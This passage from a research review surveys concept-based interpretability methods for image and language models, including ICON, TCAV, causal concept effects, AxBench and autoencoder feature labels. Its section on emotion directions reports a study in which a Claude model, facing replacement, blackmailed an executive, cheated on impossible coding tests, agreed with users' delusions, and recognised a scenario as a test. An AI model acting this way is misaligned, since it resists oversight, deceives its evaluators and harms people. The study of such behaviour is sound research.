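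The more demanding test used the clean network, which was trained on pictures without a lens. The researchers audited it on datasets in which the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. On all of them, ICON gave the lens a share of less than 1% in the last two layers. Concept classifiers gave it up to 12%, about twice an even share among the 18 labels. In a third test, the network had learned to use the lens but was trained on pictures without a timestamp, and the auditing pictures with a lens often had a timestamp too. ICON gave the timestamp less than 1%. TCAV gave it between 0.5% and 11%, depending on the auditing dataset, and TCAV with the signal directions of Pahde and colleagues consistently gave it about 9%.

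The results across layers are also plausible. ICON detects the lens in the early layers of both a clean network and one trained with the lens in 40% of melanoma pictures, as expected, since the lens is in the image. The clean network then filters it out, while the other carries it through to the logits.

These results show that ICON rarely raises a false alarm, even when the correlation is very high. They are weaker evidence that it would detect a real shortcut in such data, because the researchers tested its ability to detect the lens only on an auditing dataset with a correlation of 0.30. At 0.94, lens and melanoma share most of their variance, and the strongest-first rule could assign nearly all of it to melanoma even if the network relied partly on the lens. A near-zero score for a suspected shortcut is therefore more reassuring when the shortcut and the outcome have a low correlation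 in the auditing data.

Another way to handle correlated concepts is to separate their directions. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) trains concept directions with a loss that penalizes them for not being perpendicular, so that users can add or remove one concept without disturbing another. In photographs of celebrities, for example, the directions for "beard" and "necktie" nearly coincide because both mostly occur on men. Separating them helps with editing but doesn't show which concept the network uses.

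### Binge drinking and brain age

The researchers then audited two networks whose shortcuts were unknown. Both analyse brain scans from UK Biobank, a large health study of middle-aged and older adults. The audits used 30 concepts, including sex, income, blood pressure and scanner settings.

The first network separates weekly or daily binge drinkers from people who never binge with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON attributes about 40% of the variance in the network's final score to sex and almost no additional variance to drinking itself. Concept classifiers also rank sex highly, but they rank the drinking outcome and several health concepts highly too, so their results don't show whether the network detected a sign of drinking in the brain.

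As a check, the researchers retrained the network on a sample in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated. Accuracy fell to 53.3%, so two thirds of the margin over guessing disappeared. This is good evidence that a network could use sex as a shortcut in the original data, and it is consistent with ICON's result. It is less direct evidence about the first network, because the second was trained on data from different people.

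ICON's near-zero score for the outcome is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a classifier is right 60% of the time on two equal groups, its answers have a correlation of only about 0.2 with the truth, so the outcome could explain only 4% of the variance in those answers, even if sex played no part. ICON would almost certainly give the outcome a low score for such a weak classifier, and a faint sign of drinking could easily be part of the unexplained variance.

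The second network estimates a person's age, with an average error of 2.89 years. Researchers hope to use the gap between estimated and real age to detect diseases that age the brain, but this would not work if the estimate relied on scanner settings or social circumstances. ICON attributes about 77% of the variance in the estimate to age and under 1% to a handful of other concepts, and leaves about 22% unexplained.

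The 77% is little more than a measure of the network's accuracy. The final estimate is a single number, so PLS finds only one component. Age has the strongest association with the estimate and goes first, so its share is the squared correlation between estimated and real age. Any equally accurate network would get about the same figure, whatever features it used.

High accuracy can even hide a shortcut from ICON. Suppose a logit is the sum of a shortcut and a genuine signal that are independent and vary equally, so each supplies half of its variance. If the outcome has a correlation of 0.8 with this logit and is linked to the shortcut only through it, the outcome enters the decomposition first and is credited with 64% of the variance. The shortcut then adds only 9.5%. The simulation probably revealed little about this risk, because its networks were only about 76% accurate and the outcome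 was more weakly correlated with the logit.

The evidence for the brain-age result therefore comes mainly from two checks the researchers added. They took the five concepts that each method ranked highest after age, eight distinct concepts in all. For the first check, they drew test groups in which a concept no longer correlated with age, and compared the network's error on them with its error on control groups of the same ages. If the network used the concept as a stand-in for age, its error should be higher on the test groups. For the second, they predicted both the network's estimate and the concept from age and the other seven concepts, and tested whether the residuals correlated.

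| Concept | ICON | Concept classifier | Change in error (years) | Dependence beyond age and the other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan date | 0.004 | 0.001 | not testable | yes |
| Reaction time | 0.001 | 0.082 | +0.010 | yes |
| Frequency of alcohol use | 0.001 | 0.007 | −0.031 | yes |
| Scanner table position | 0.001 | 0.000 | −0.069 | no |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.001 | 0.072 | +0.038 | no |
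| Household income | 0.000 | 0.072 | +0.024 | no |
| Sex | 0.000 | 0.108 | −0.002 | no |
| Employment status | 0.000 | 0.360 | not testable | no |

None of the changes in error was significant. The second check found a dependence for exactly the three concepts that ICON ranked highest after age, and for none of the three that only the concept classifiers had picked. The score for employment status is most likely high because retired people are older, so an estimate of someone's age also carries information about whether they work.

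This supports ICON over the concept classifiers, with some reservations. The concept that each method ranked first couldn't be tested in the first check, because some age groups lacked whole categories, such as retired people among the youngest. Blood pressure narrowly missed significance in the second check (0.0065 against a threshold of 0.0063). Like ICON, the second check adjusts for age and the other concepts, so it doesn't test whether that adjustment is right. The first check does test this, and it makes a large hidden shortcut unlikely for the six concepts it covers.

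### Variance and use

ICON assumes that a layer represents concepts linearly. It would therefore attribute no variance to "striped" in Crabbé and van der Schaar's square, where the striped animals are at opposite corners. The variance due to "striped" would be counted as unexplained, along with the variance due to anything unlabelled, and ICON can't separate the two. In the skin-cancer networks, the unexplained share was about 0.8 or more in every hidden layer, so the percentages for the second-to-last layer are shares of at most about a fifth of its variance.

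The original fault also returns when a concept is missing. In the opening example, if nobody had labelled the lens, ICON would credit the timestamp with 36% of the layer, as a regression on the timestamp alone does. The user could tell from the unexplained 64% that something was missing, but the timestamp would still look like a shortcut.

Even with a complete list of concepts, all perfectly linear, the share of a hidden layer's variance that a concept explains may be a poor guide to how much the model uses it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output two independent features of a list of binary inputs, with one output for each feature. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both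 perfectly, yet the easy feature accounted for over half of the variance just before the outputs and the hard one for about 5%, as Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases*.

An audit by variance would therefore score one feature about ten times as high as the other, although both play the same role in the network's computation. Part of this difference comes from the order of learning, since it narrowed when Lampinen and colleagues taught the networks the hard feature first. A feature's share of the variance also depended on how often it occurred in the training data.

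ICON's researchers recommend following a concept through several layers up to the prediction and confirming any suspicion with a separate test. Following it to the prediction is sensible because variance in the logit is by definition variance in the network's answer. But even at the logit, a concept's share depends on how common it is in the auditing dataset. Band-aids appear in 184 of the ISIC pictures, or 0.7%. If a band-aid lowered the melanoma logit by 5, it would contribute 25 · 0.007 · 0.993 = 0.17 to the variance. A harmless feature that appeared in half of the pictures and shifted the logit by 1 would contribute 0.25. ICON would rank the band-aid lower, even though a band-aid could reverse the diagnosis for any patient who wears one.

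*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) tests whether the prediction depends statistically on a concept, alone or given the other concepts, instead of measuring shares of variance. The conditional version tests much the same thing as the second brain-age check. Both versions still rely on finding the right combinations of concepts in existing data.

### Changing the concept instead of adjusting for it

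The most direct way to find out whether band-aids matter is to add one to a picture and see what happens to the score. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define a concept's importance this way:

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)].

Here f(I) is the classifier's output for an image I, and do(C = 1) means putting the concept into the image and leaving everything else unchanged. An ordinary average would instead use images that happen to contain the concept. In their example, cars and bicycles have a correlation of 0.8 in street scenes, but the bicycle classifier doesn't use cars. Editing out the cars hardly changes the bicycle score, so the CaCE of "car" is about zero.

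Goyal and colleagues tested this on images of a single red or green bar, which a network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. They varied how strongly colour was correlated with orientation, and could find the true effect of colour by repainting the bars.

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect | Difference in average output | TCAV | Estimate from generated pairs |
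|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 |

In the first row, the network doesn't use colour, but TCAV gives colour a score of 0.76. The gap between 0.76 and 0.00 exaggerates the mistake, because TCAV's neutral value is 0.5 and its score isn't an effect size, but a user would still conclude that colour matters. The table also shows that you can't tell how much a network uses a concept from a correlation in the training data. In another version, where 90% of one class and 10% of the other were red, the network still made the same prediction when only the colour changed.

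Photographs are harder to repaint, so the researchers instead used a generative network that draws two images differing only in the concept (last column). Its estimates were close to the true effect here and in scenes with a pasted object (0.651 against 0.694 in the most biased case). A variant that redraws a real picture with the concept flipped did much worse, estimating 0.04 instead of 0.39 in the second row. The generator can also learn the correlation it is meant to remove, for instance by drawing cars whenever it draws bicycles.

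The researchers therefore suggest two checks. Changing the class label itself should have a large effect, and changing a meaningless random label should have none. They add that passing both doesn't prove that an estimate is correct.

CaCE also assumes that one concept can change while the others stay fixed, and for some concepts it is unclear what should stay fixed. In a job application, gender might influence education and experience, which in turn influence how good the candidate looks. Changing only the word "she" is a different intervention from changing gender together with its consequences, and a model could respond to the second but not the first. An adjustment like ICON's is closer to changing only the word, since it attributes little to gender when education is the better explanation.

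*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) uses the second kind to test explanations of language models. An earlier benchmark, *CEBaB*, relied on people to rewrite restaurant reviews. *LIBERTy* instead specifies how concepts influence one another and has GPT-4o write a text from the concepts' values. It then changes one concept, updates the concepts that depend on it, and has GPT-4o write the text again with the same invented author and outline. The reference effect is the difference between the explained model's predictions for the two texts.

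They measured how often an explanation puts two such changes in the right order. Guessing would be right about half the time. The best method, which compares each text with similar texts that have the other concept value, scored 0.74. Asking a language model to write the altered text scored 0.49, and erasing the concept from the activations scored 0.46, so neither was better than guessing. A global method built on TCAV directions found only one of the three most important concepts in each of the two cases the researchers list. The references are exact for these artificial texts, but real job applications may follow different causal rules.

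A third option is to intervene inside the network. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) freeze a trained network and add a new final part that represents each concept with its own vector. Setting a vector to zero removes that concept's contribution. They train the new part so that the concepts present can reproduce the right output and their separate contributions add up.

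Training also requires the output to stay the same when an absent concept is switched on. This is odd, because a model that uses "has yellow belly" to identify birds should change its output when a yellow belly is added, and CaCE measures that change. The intervention is exact, but Rountree and colleagues claim only that it describes the new part's behaviour. Like a post-hoc bottleneck, the intervention can't show whether the frozen network relied on the same concepts, which an audit of that network must determine.

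## Language models: concept directions from labelled text and written labels for features

For a language model, the probe dataset is a collection of texts that researchers take from an existing corpus or generate with another model. The network computes an activation for every token, but a label such as "angry" usually applies to a whole passage, so a method must specify which tokens' activations it uses.

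The choice matters because, in most current language models, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) compares "The bar closes at 4" with "The bar is made of metal". The activations at "bar" are identical in the two sentences, so they can't be used to tell which kind of bar is meant. Activations at early tokens may therefore contain no information about a concept that is obvious from the rest of the passage.

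Concept methods and token attribution also give different kinds of explanation for the same text. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by their employer, Anthropic. In one test, a user feels great after taking 8,000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol and asks for help getting more. If the model replies with a warning, token attribution would probably give the dose a high score. This would identify the evidence but not how the model interpreted it. The researchers instead compared the message with one that gave a safe dose of 1,000 mg. In the later layers, activation along a "terrified" direction was higher for the dangerous dose, most clearly just before the reply began. In the early layers, changing the digit made no systematic difference. The model apparently combined the dose with its context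 to represent something like danger, although this comparison doesn't show how much the reply depended on that representation.

### From passages to a direction

The simplest way to learn such a direction is again to take the difference of means, averaging each group's activations over the tokens of its passages. A token's concept score is the dot product of its activation with this direction.

Suppose a layer has two units, one that responds to anger and one that responds to storytelling. The average activation is (3, 2) for angry stories, (1, 2) for calm stories and (1, 0) for encyclopedia articles. Subtracting the calm average from the angry one gives (2, 0), which represents anger alone. Subtracting the article average instead gives (2, 2), or (0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length 1. With this second direction, a calm story at (1, 2) and an angry letter at (3, 0) both score 2.12. As with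 pictures, the two groups should differ only in the concept. Researchers can match the groups more closely by generating the texts, but generation can also introduce other differences.

### Detecting 500 concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared many ways of finding concepts in two versions of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. They tested 500 concepts at each of four layers, with 144 training passages per concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote the half that contained the concept, and Gemma wrote the other half. The test passages also included hard negatives, in which GPT-4o-mini used a related word in a different sense.

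The table gives the average area under the ROC curve for detection, where random guessing scores 0.5, and a score from 0 to 2 for steering. Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the model's activations while it writes. A language model rated how well the steered text included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent English. Two rows use features from a sparse autoencoder.

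| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with the training passages | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its written label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
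| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | – |
| Input times gradient | 0.246 | – |

The word-count result makes the high detection scores less impressive, because counting words doesn't use Gemma's activations. Wu and colleagues attribute this result to statistical biases in generated text. The directions could depend on the same biases, since the two groups of training passages have different authors. The hard negatives reduce this problem but don't remove it. If they made up half of the negatives, a detector that responded only to GPT-4o-mini's style would still score 0.75.

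The linear classifier detects concepts as well as the difference of means does but steers much worse. This fits Pahde and colleagues' finding that a classifier's weights can point away from the direction in which a concept moves activations. More generally, how well a method detects concepts here predicts poorly how well it steers. For example, choosing autoencoder features with the training passages raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score.

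The last two rows are token attribution methods. Their values below 0.5 mean that passages with the concept usually scored lower than passages without it. Wu and colleagues applied these methods to a classifier trained on Gemma's activations and combined the token scores into one score per passage. These scores detected concepts badly, but the test did not measure how well they explain an output.

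### A few tokens carry most of the evidence

AxBench defines a passage's score inconsistently, once as the maximum of its token scores and once as their mean. The two definitions can give very different scores. Suppose an angry email has 40 tokens, four scoring 3 and the rest 0, while every token of a harmless email scores 0.3. Both emails have a mean of 0.3, but the maximum is 3 for the angry email and 0.3 for the harmless one.

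In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) report that real concept scores look rather like those in the angry email. They studied directions for concepts such as "joy" in texts and images annotated to show where the concept occurs. Many tokens inside a passage marked as joyful scored no higher than tokens from texts without joy. On one image dataset, even in the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens showing a concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without it. Yet most images with the concept had at least one token above that level.

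The researchers call the highest-scoring tokens SuperActivators and detect a concept by checking whether a text contains any of them. The table compares this method with alternatives on three text datasets, using Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta. The F1-score combines precision and recall, and higher is better.

| What the method reads | PERSUADE | El Capitan | GoEmotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random token | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
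| The last token | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| The mean of all tokens | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| One embedding of the whole text | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| SuperActivators | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

Using the last token, a common choice, detected concepts no better than using a random token. Including scores below the top 5–10% of those inside the concept made detection worse.

Goldberg and colleagues explain this by attention, the operation that lets a token take in information from others. They consider an attention head that both reads and writes along the concept direction. If token i has score sᵢ, its new score is

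sᵢ + λ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ sⱼ,

where the weights αᵢⱼ add up to 1 and are proportional to exp(γ sᵢ sⱼ). High-scoring tokens therefore attend mostly to other high-scoring tokens. Take a passage of 20 tokens in which 18 score 0, one scores 1 and one scores 2, and set λ and γ to 1. After one step, the scores are 0.15, 1.62 and 3.46. The gap between the top two tokens has grown from 1 to 1.84, and the gap below them from 1 to 1.47.

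This calculation ignores everything else a layer does, but the researchers found heads of this type for every concept in every model they studied. Disabling them shrank the gaps more than disabling random heads did. The result means that a passage's average score can hide a concept that is clearly present, though a direction learned by averaging over all tokens can still be a good one.

### Emotion directions and behaviour

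Sofroniew and colleagues learned directions for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word, they had the model write 1,200 short stories, 12 on each of 100 topics, about a character who feels that emotion. They then computed the direction as follows:

1. Average the activations within each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
2. Average over the stories for one emotion and subtract the average over all emotions. This removes what the stories have in common, such as being stories.
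3. Record activations on emotionally neutral transcripts, find the main directions in which these vary, and remove those directions from the result.

The recipe can also be used on other models. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), which studies simulated legal testimony, applied it to 23 emotions in Llama 3.1. It had Claude Opus 4.5 write the stories and banned the emotion's name and direct synonyms, so that the direction would not simply represent the word.

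Sofroniew and colleagues tested the effect on behaviour by steering the model during a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns from company emails that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" direction, at 5% of the activations' usual length, raised this rate to 72%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0%. Adding the "calm" direction lowered the rate to 0%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66%. The researchers used an earlier version of the model because the released version identified the scenario as a test so readily that it did not blackmail anyone.

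Another test used seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The share of runs in which the model cheated rose from about 5% with strong steering against the "desperate" direction to about 70% with strong steering towards it. Some of the cheating transcripts contained no visible sign of desperation. Adding the "loving" direction made the model more likely to agree with users' delusions, and subtracting it made the replies harsher.

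These results are much stronger evidence than a detection score because the researchers changed the activations and measured the model's behaviour. General disruption is an unlikely explanation, since opposite steering had opposite effects and steering with either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Sofroniew and colleagues add that emotion representations are not the only causes of these behaviours and that the results do not imply that the model feels anything.

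The label "desperate" is less certain than the direction's effect on blackmail. Desperate characters in stories often do drastic things, so the direction might partly represent drastic action, which would also make blackmail more likely. The researchers expect some confounds from the stories to remain. Directions learned from stories in which desperate people do nothing drastic would help separate desperation from drastic action.

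They also report a failed attempt to find emotion directions. They trained a classifier on generated dialogues to recognise which of 15 emotions a speaker had, even when the speaker hid it. Its accuracy on held-out examples was 39% to 83%, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But the ordinary documents that activated its directions most strongly contained little discernible emotion. The classifier had probably learned peculiarities of the generated dialogues, which testing on more of them could not reveal.

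### Features with labels that a model writes

Learning a direction from labelled text requires choosing the concept first. A sparse autoencoder finds its directions without labels. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature amounts z, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder adds up one direction d per active feature:

x = Σ z_f d_f + b + e,

where b is a constant and e is the error that the features leave. Training makes e small while penalising the number of active features. Jørgensen and Hansen describe the features as linear classifiers whose labels are unknown.

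Since a model can have millions of features, researchers have a second language model write the labels. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) uses this procedure:

1. Run 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens each through the model and rescale the feature's activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Show GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest activations, and have it describe when the feature is active.
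3. Give the description to another model, GPT-3.5, and have it predict the activation on each token of further fragments.
4. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

This is known as simulation. Labels based only on the strongest activations can be wrong for weaker ones, as with the units that Network Dissection labelled. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) therefore shows the labelling model 40 examples spread over ten levels of activation.

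*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes two simpler tests. In detection, the scoring model uses the label to predict whether a passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model uses the label to predict whether those tokens activate the feature. A label that names the right word but omits the necessary context can score well in fuzzing but worse in detection, so it helps to use both tests.

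### What the scores measure

A high score is evidence for a label only if the scoring model could not have achieved it without the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, checked this on fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 features from the public website Neuronpedia. The site had cut the passages so that the strongest activation was almost always on the middle token. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that were given the labels.

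Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. If the program had placed the marks on inactive passages at random, the rule would have scored 0.880 and would not have been reliably better than the language models. In the few cases where the middle token gave the wrong answer, the models rarely gave that answer. A model could pass the test without the labels, but there is little sign that these models passed it that way.

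Simulation has a similar weakness. For each neuron, OpenAI's benchmark first lists the five sequences that activate it most strongly. Across 400 neurons, the predictions of a rule that assumed activity on only those five sequences had an average correlation of 0.227 with the actual activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the labels.

Chen then built a fairer test from ordinary web text, with the strongest activation at a random position. On 49 features, a commercial model called Jev reached a correlation of 0.331 using the correct labels and 0.013 using shuffled ones, while an open Llama model reached 0.194 and 0.019. The labels therefore contain information about the features, but they are far from complete descriptions, because a correlation of 0.331 corresponds to only about 11% of the variance in the activations. The problem with the old passages may affect the size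 of the scores more than the ranking of features, because Jev ranked the 49 features similarly on both sets of passages.

Chen also cites work by Heap and colleagues in which automated scores were high even for features of language models with random weights. A high score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model learned in training.

AxBench provides further evidence that the labels are a weak point. It used Neuronpedia labels as its concepts, and features chosen with the training passages detected these concepts far better than the features that carried the labels. The autoencoder therefore often contained a feature that matched the label much better than the one it was attached to.

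Jørgensen and Hansen replaced written labels with the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They matched each feature with the tag it predicted best, much as Network Dissection matches units with Broden concepts, and kept the 50 best pairs that passed further filters. On several forums, steering Gemma with these features worked about as well as LoRA, a light form of retraining, but less well than prompting.

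Part of this improvement comes from selection, because the chosen features steered better than random ones even with their old labels. The study shows that some features have accurate labels and the expected effect on the output, but not that this is typical. In their survey of written labels, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) find a growing demand for this kind of causal evaluation.

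### One neuron, three meanings

An accurate summary of a unit's strongest activations may hold for only one corpus. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. The top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described a historical event, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Someone who looked at only one of these corpora could have labelled the neuron with confidence.

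To check how common this is, two annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences from four corpora, without knowing whether the sentences came from the top of a ranking or were random. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, 82% of random directions and 14% of random sets. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the corpora.

The result for random directions differs from Network Dissection's rotation test, in which random mixtures of units matched far fewer concepts. One likely reason is that the last layer of BERT, unlike AlexNet's convolutional layers, does not end in a ReLU, so nothing favours directions aligned with single units. The tests also differ, since an annotator can accept any pattern, while Network Dissection counts only matches with a fixed vocabulary.

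Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion mainly by geometry. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and share a topic. Different corpora occupy different regions of activation space, so their furthest sentences have different topics. A direction may still have a constant meaning within one corpus or across all of them, so the researchers tested whether particular words became steadily more or less frequent along a neuron's axis. In the novels, 13.4% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady increase, but only 3.0% of all pairs did so in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. About 1.5% would do so by chance if the two corpora were unrelated. Some meanings therefore carry over, but most of the trends in one corpus are absent from the other.

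The experiment was limited to one activation per sentence, taken from a special token at the start, and mainly to the last layer of one model. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons tied to predicting one particular next word should be less affected by the illusion, and it draws its examples from a mixture of corpora. It concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron activated most strongly in only one type of text. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) treats the illusion as a hazard of inferring a neuron's meaning from dataset samples.

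Labels for autoencoder features can mislead in the same way, because they also come from the top examples in some corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing a label on several corpora, which is an easy precaution. Sofroniew and colleagues did this for their emotion directions, using web documents and conversations unlike the training stories. Jørgensen and Hansen prefer to check labels by steering, because if a feature makes a model write about baseball, its connection with baseball doesn't depend on the choice of examples. However, steering can confirm only what a feature causes, and a feature that detects baseball might have some other effect.

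### Concepts without a full sum

Labels describe what activates a feature, and steering measures how the output responds to a direction, but neither divides an output among concepts. An autoencoder at the last layer could in principle do this for the logit of a single next token. Suppose the last-layer activation is (2, 1, 4) and the token's weights are (3, 2, 1), as in the toy network. If one feature has amount 2 and direction (1, 0, 1), and another has amount 1.5 and direction (0, 0, 1), the reconstruction error is (0, 1, 0.5). The features contribute 8 and 1.5 to the logit, and the error contributes 2.5, for a total of 12.

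At earlier layers, the rest of the network is nonlinear, so this sum is no longer exact. Sofroniew and colleagues multiply their emotion directions by the output weights and find, for example, that the "desperate" direction raises the logits of "urgent" and "bankrupt". The result is a sensitivity, and the calculation skips the last third of the network.

A whole reply is even harder to decompose, because the model computes new logits for every token and each token changes the context for the next. "Blackmail" is a judgement about the finished text, so it has no logit to decompose. The increase from 22% to 72% measures the effect of adding desperation, not the share of the original 22% that was due to desperation already present.
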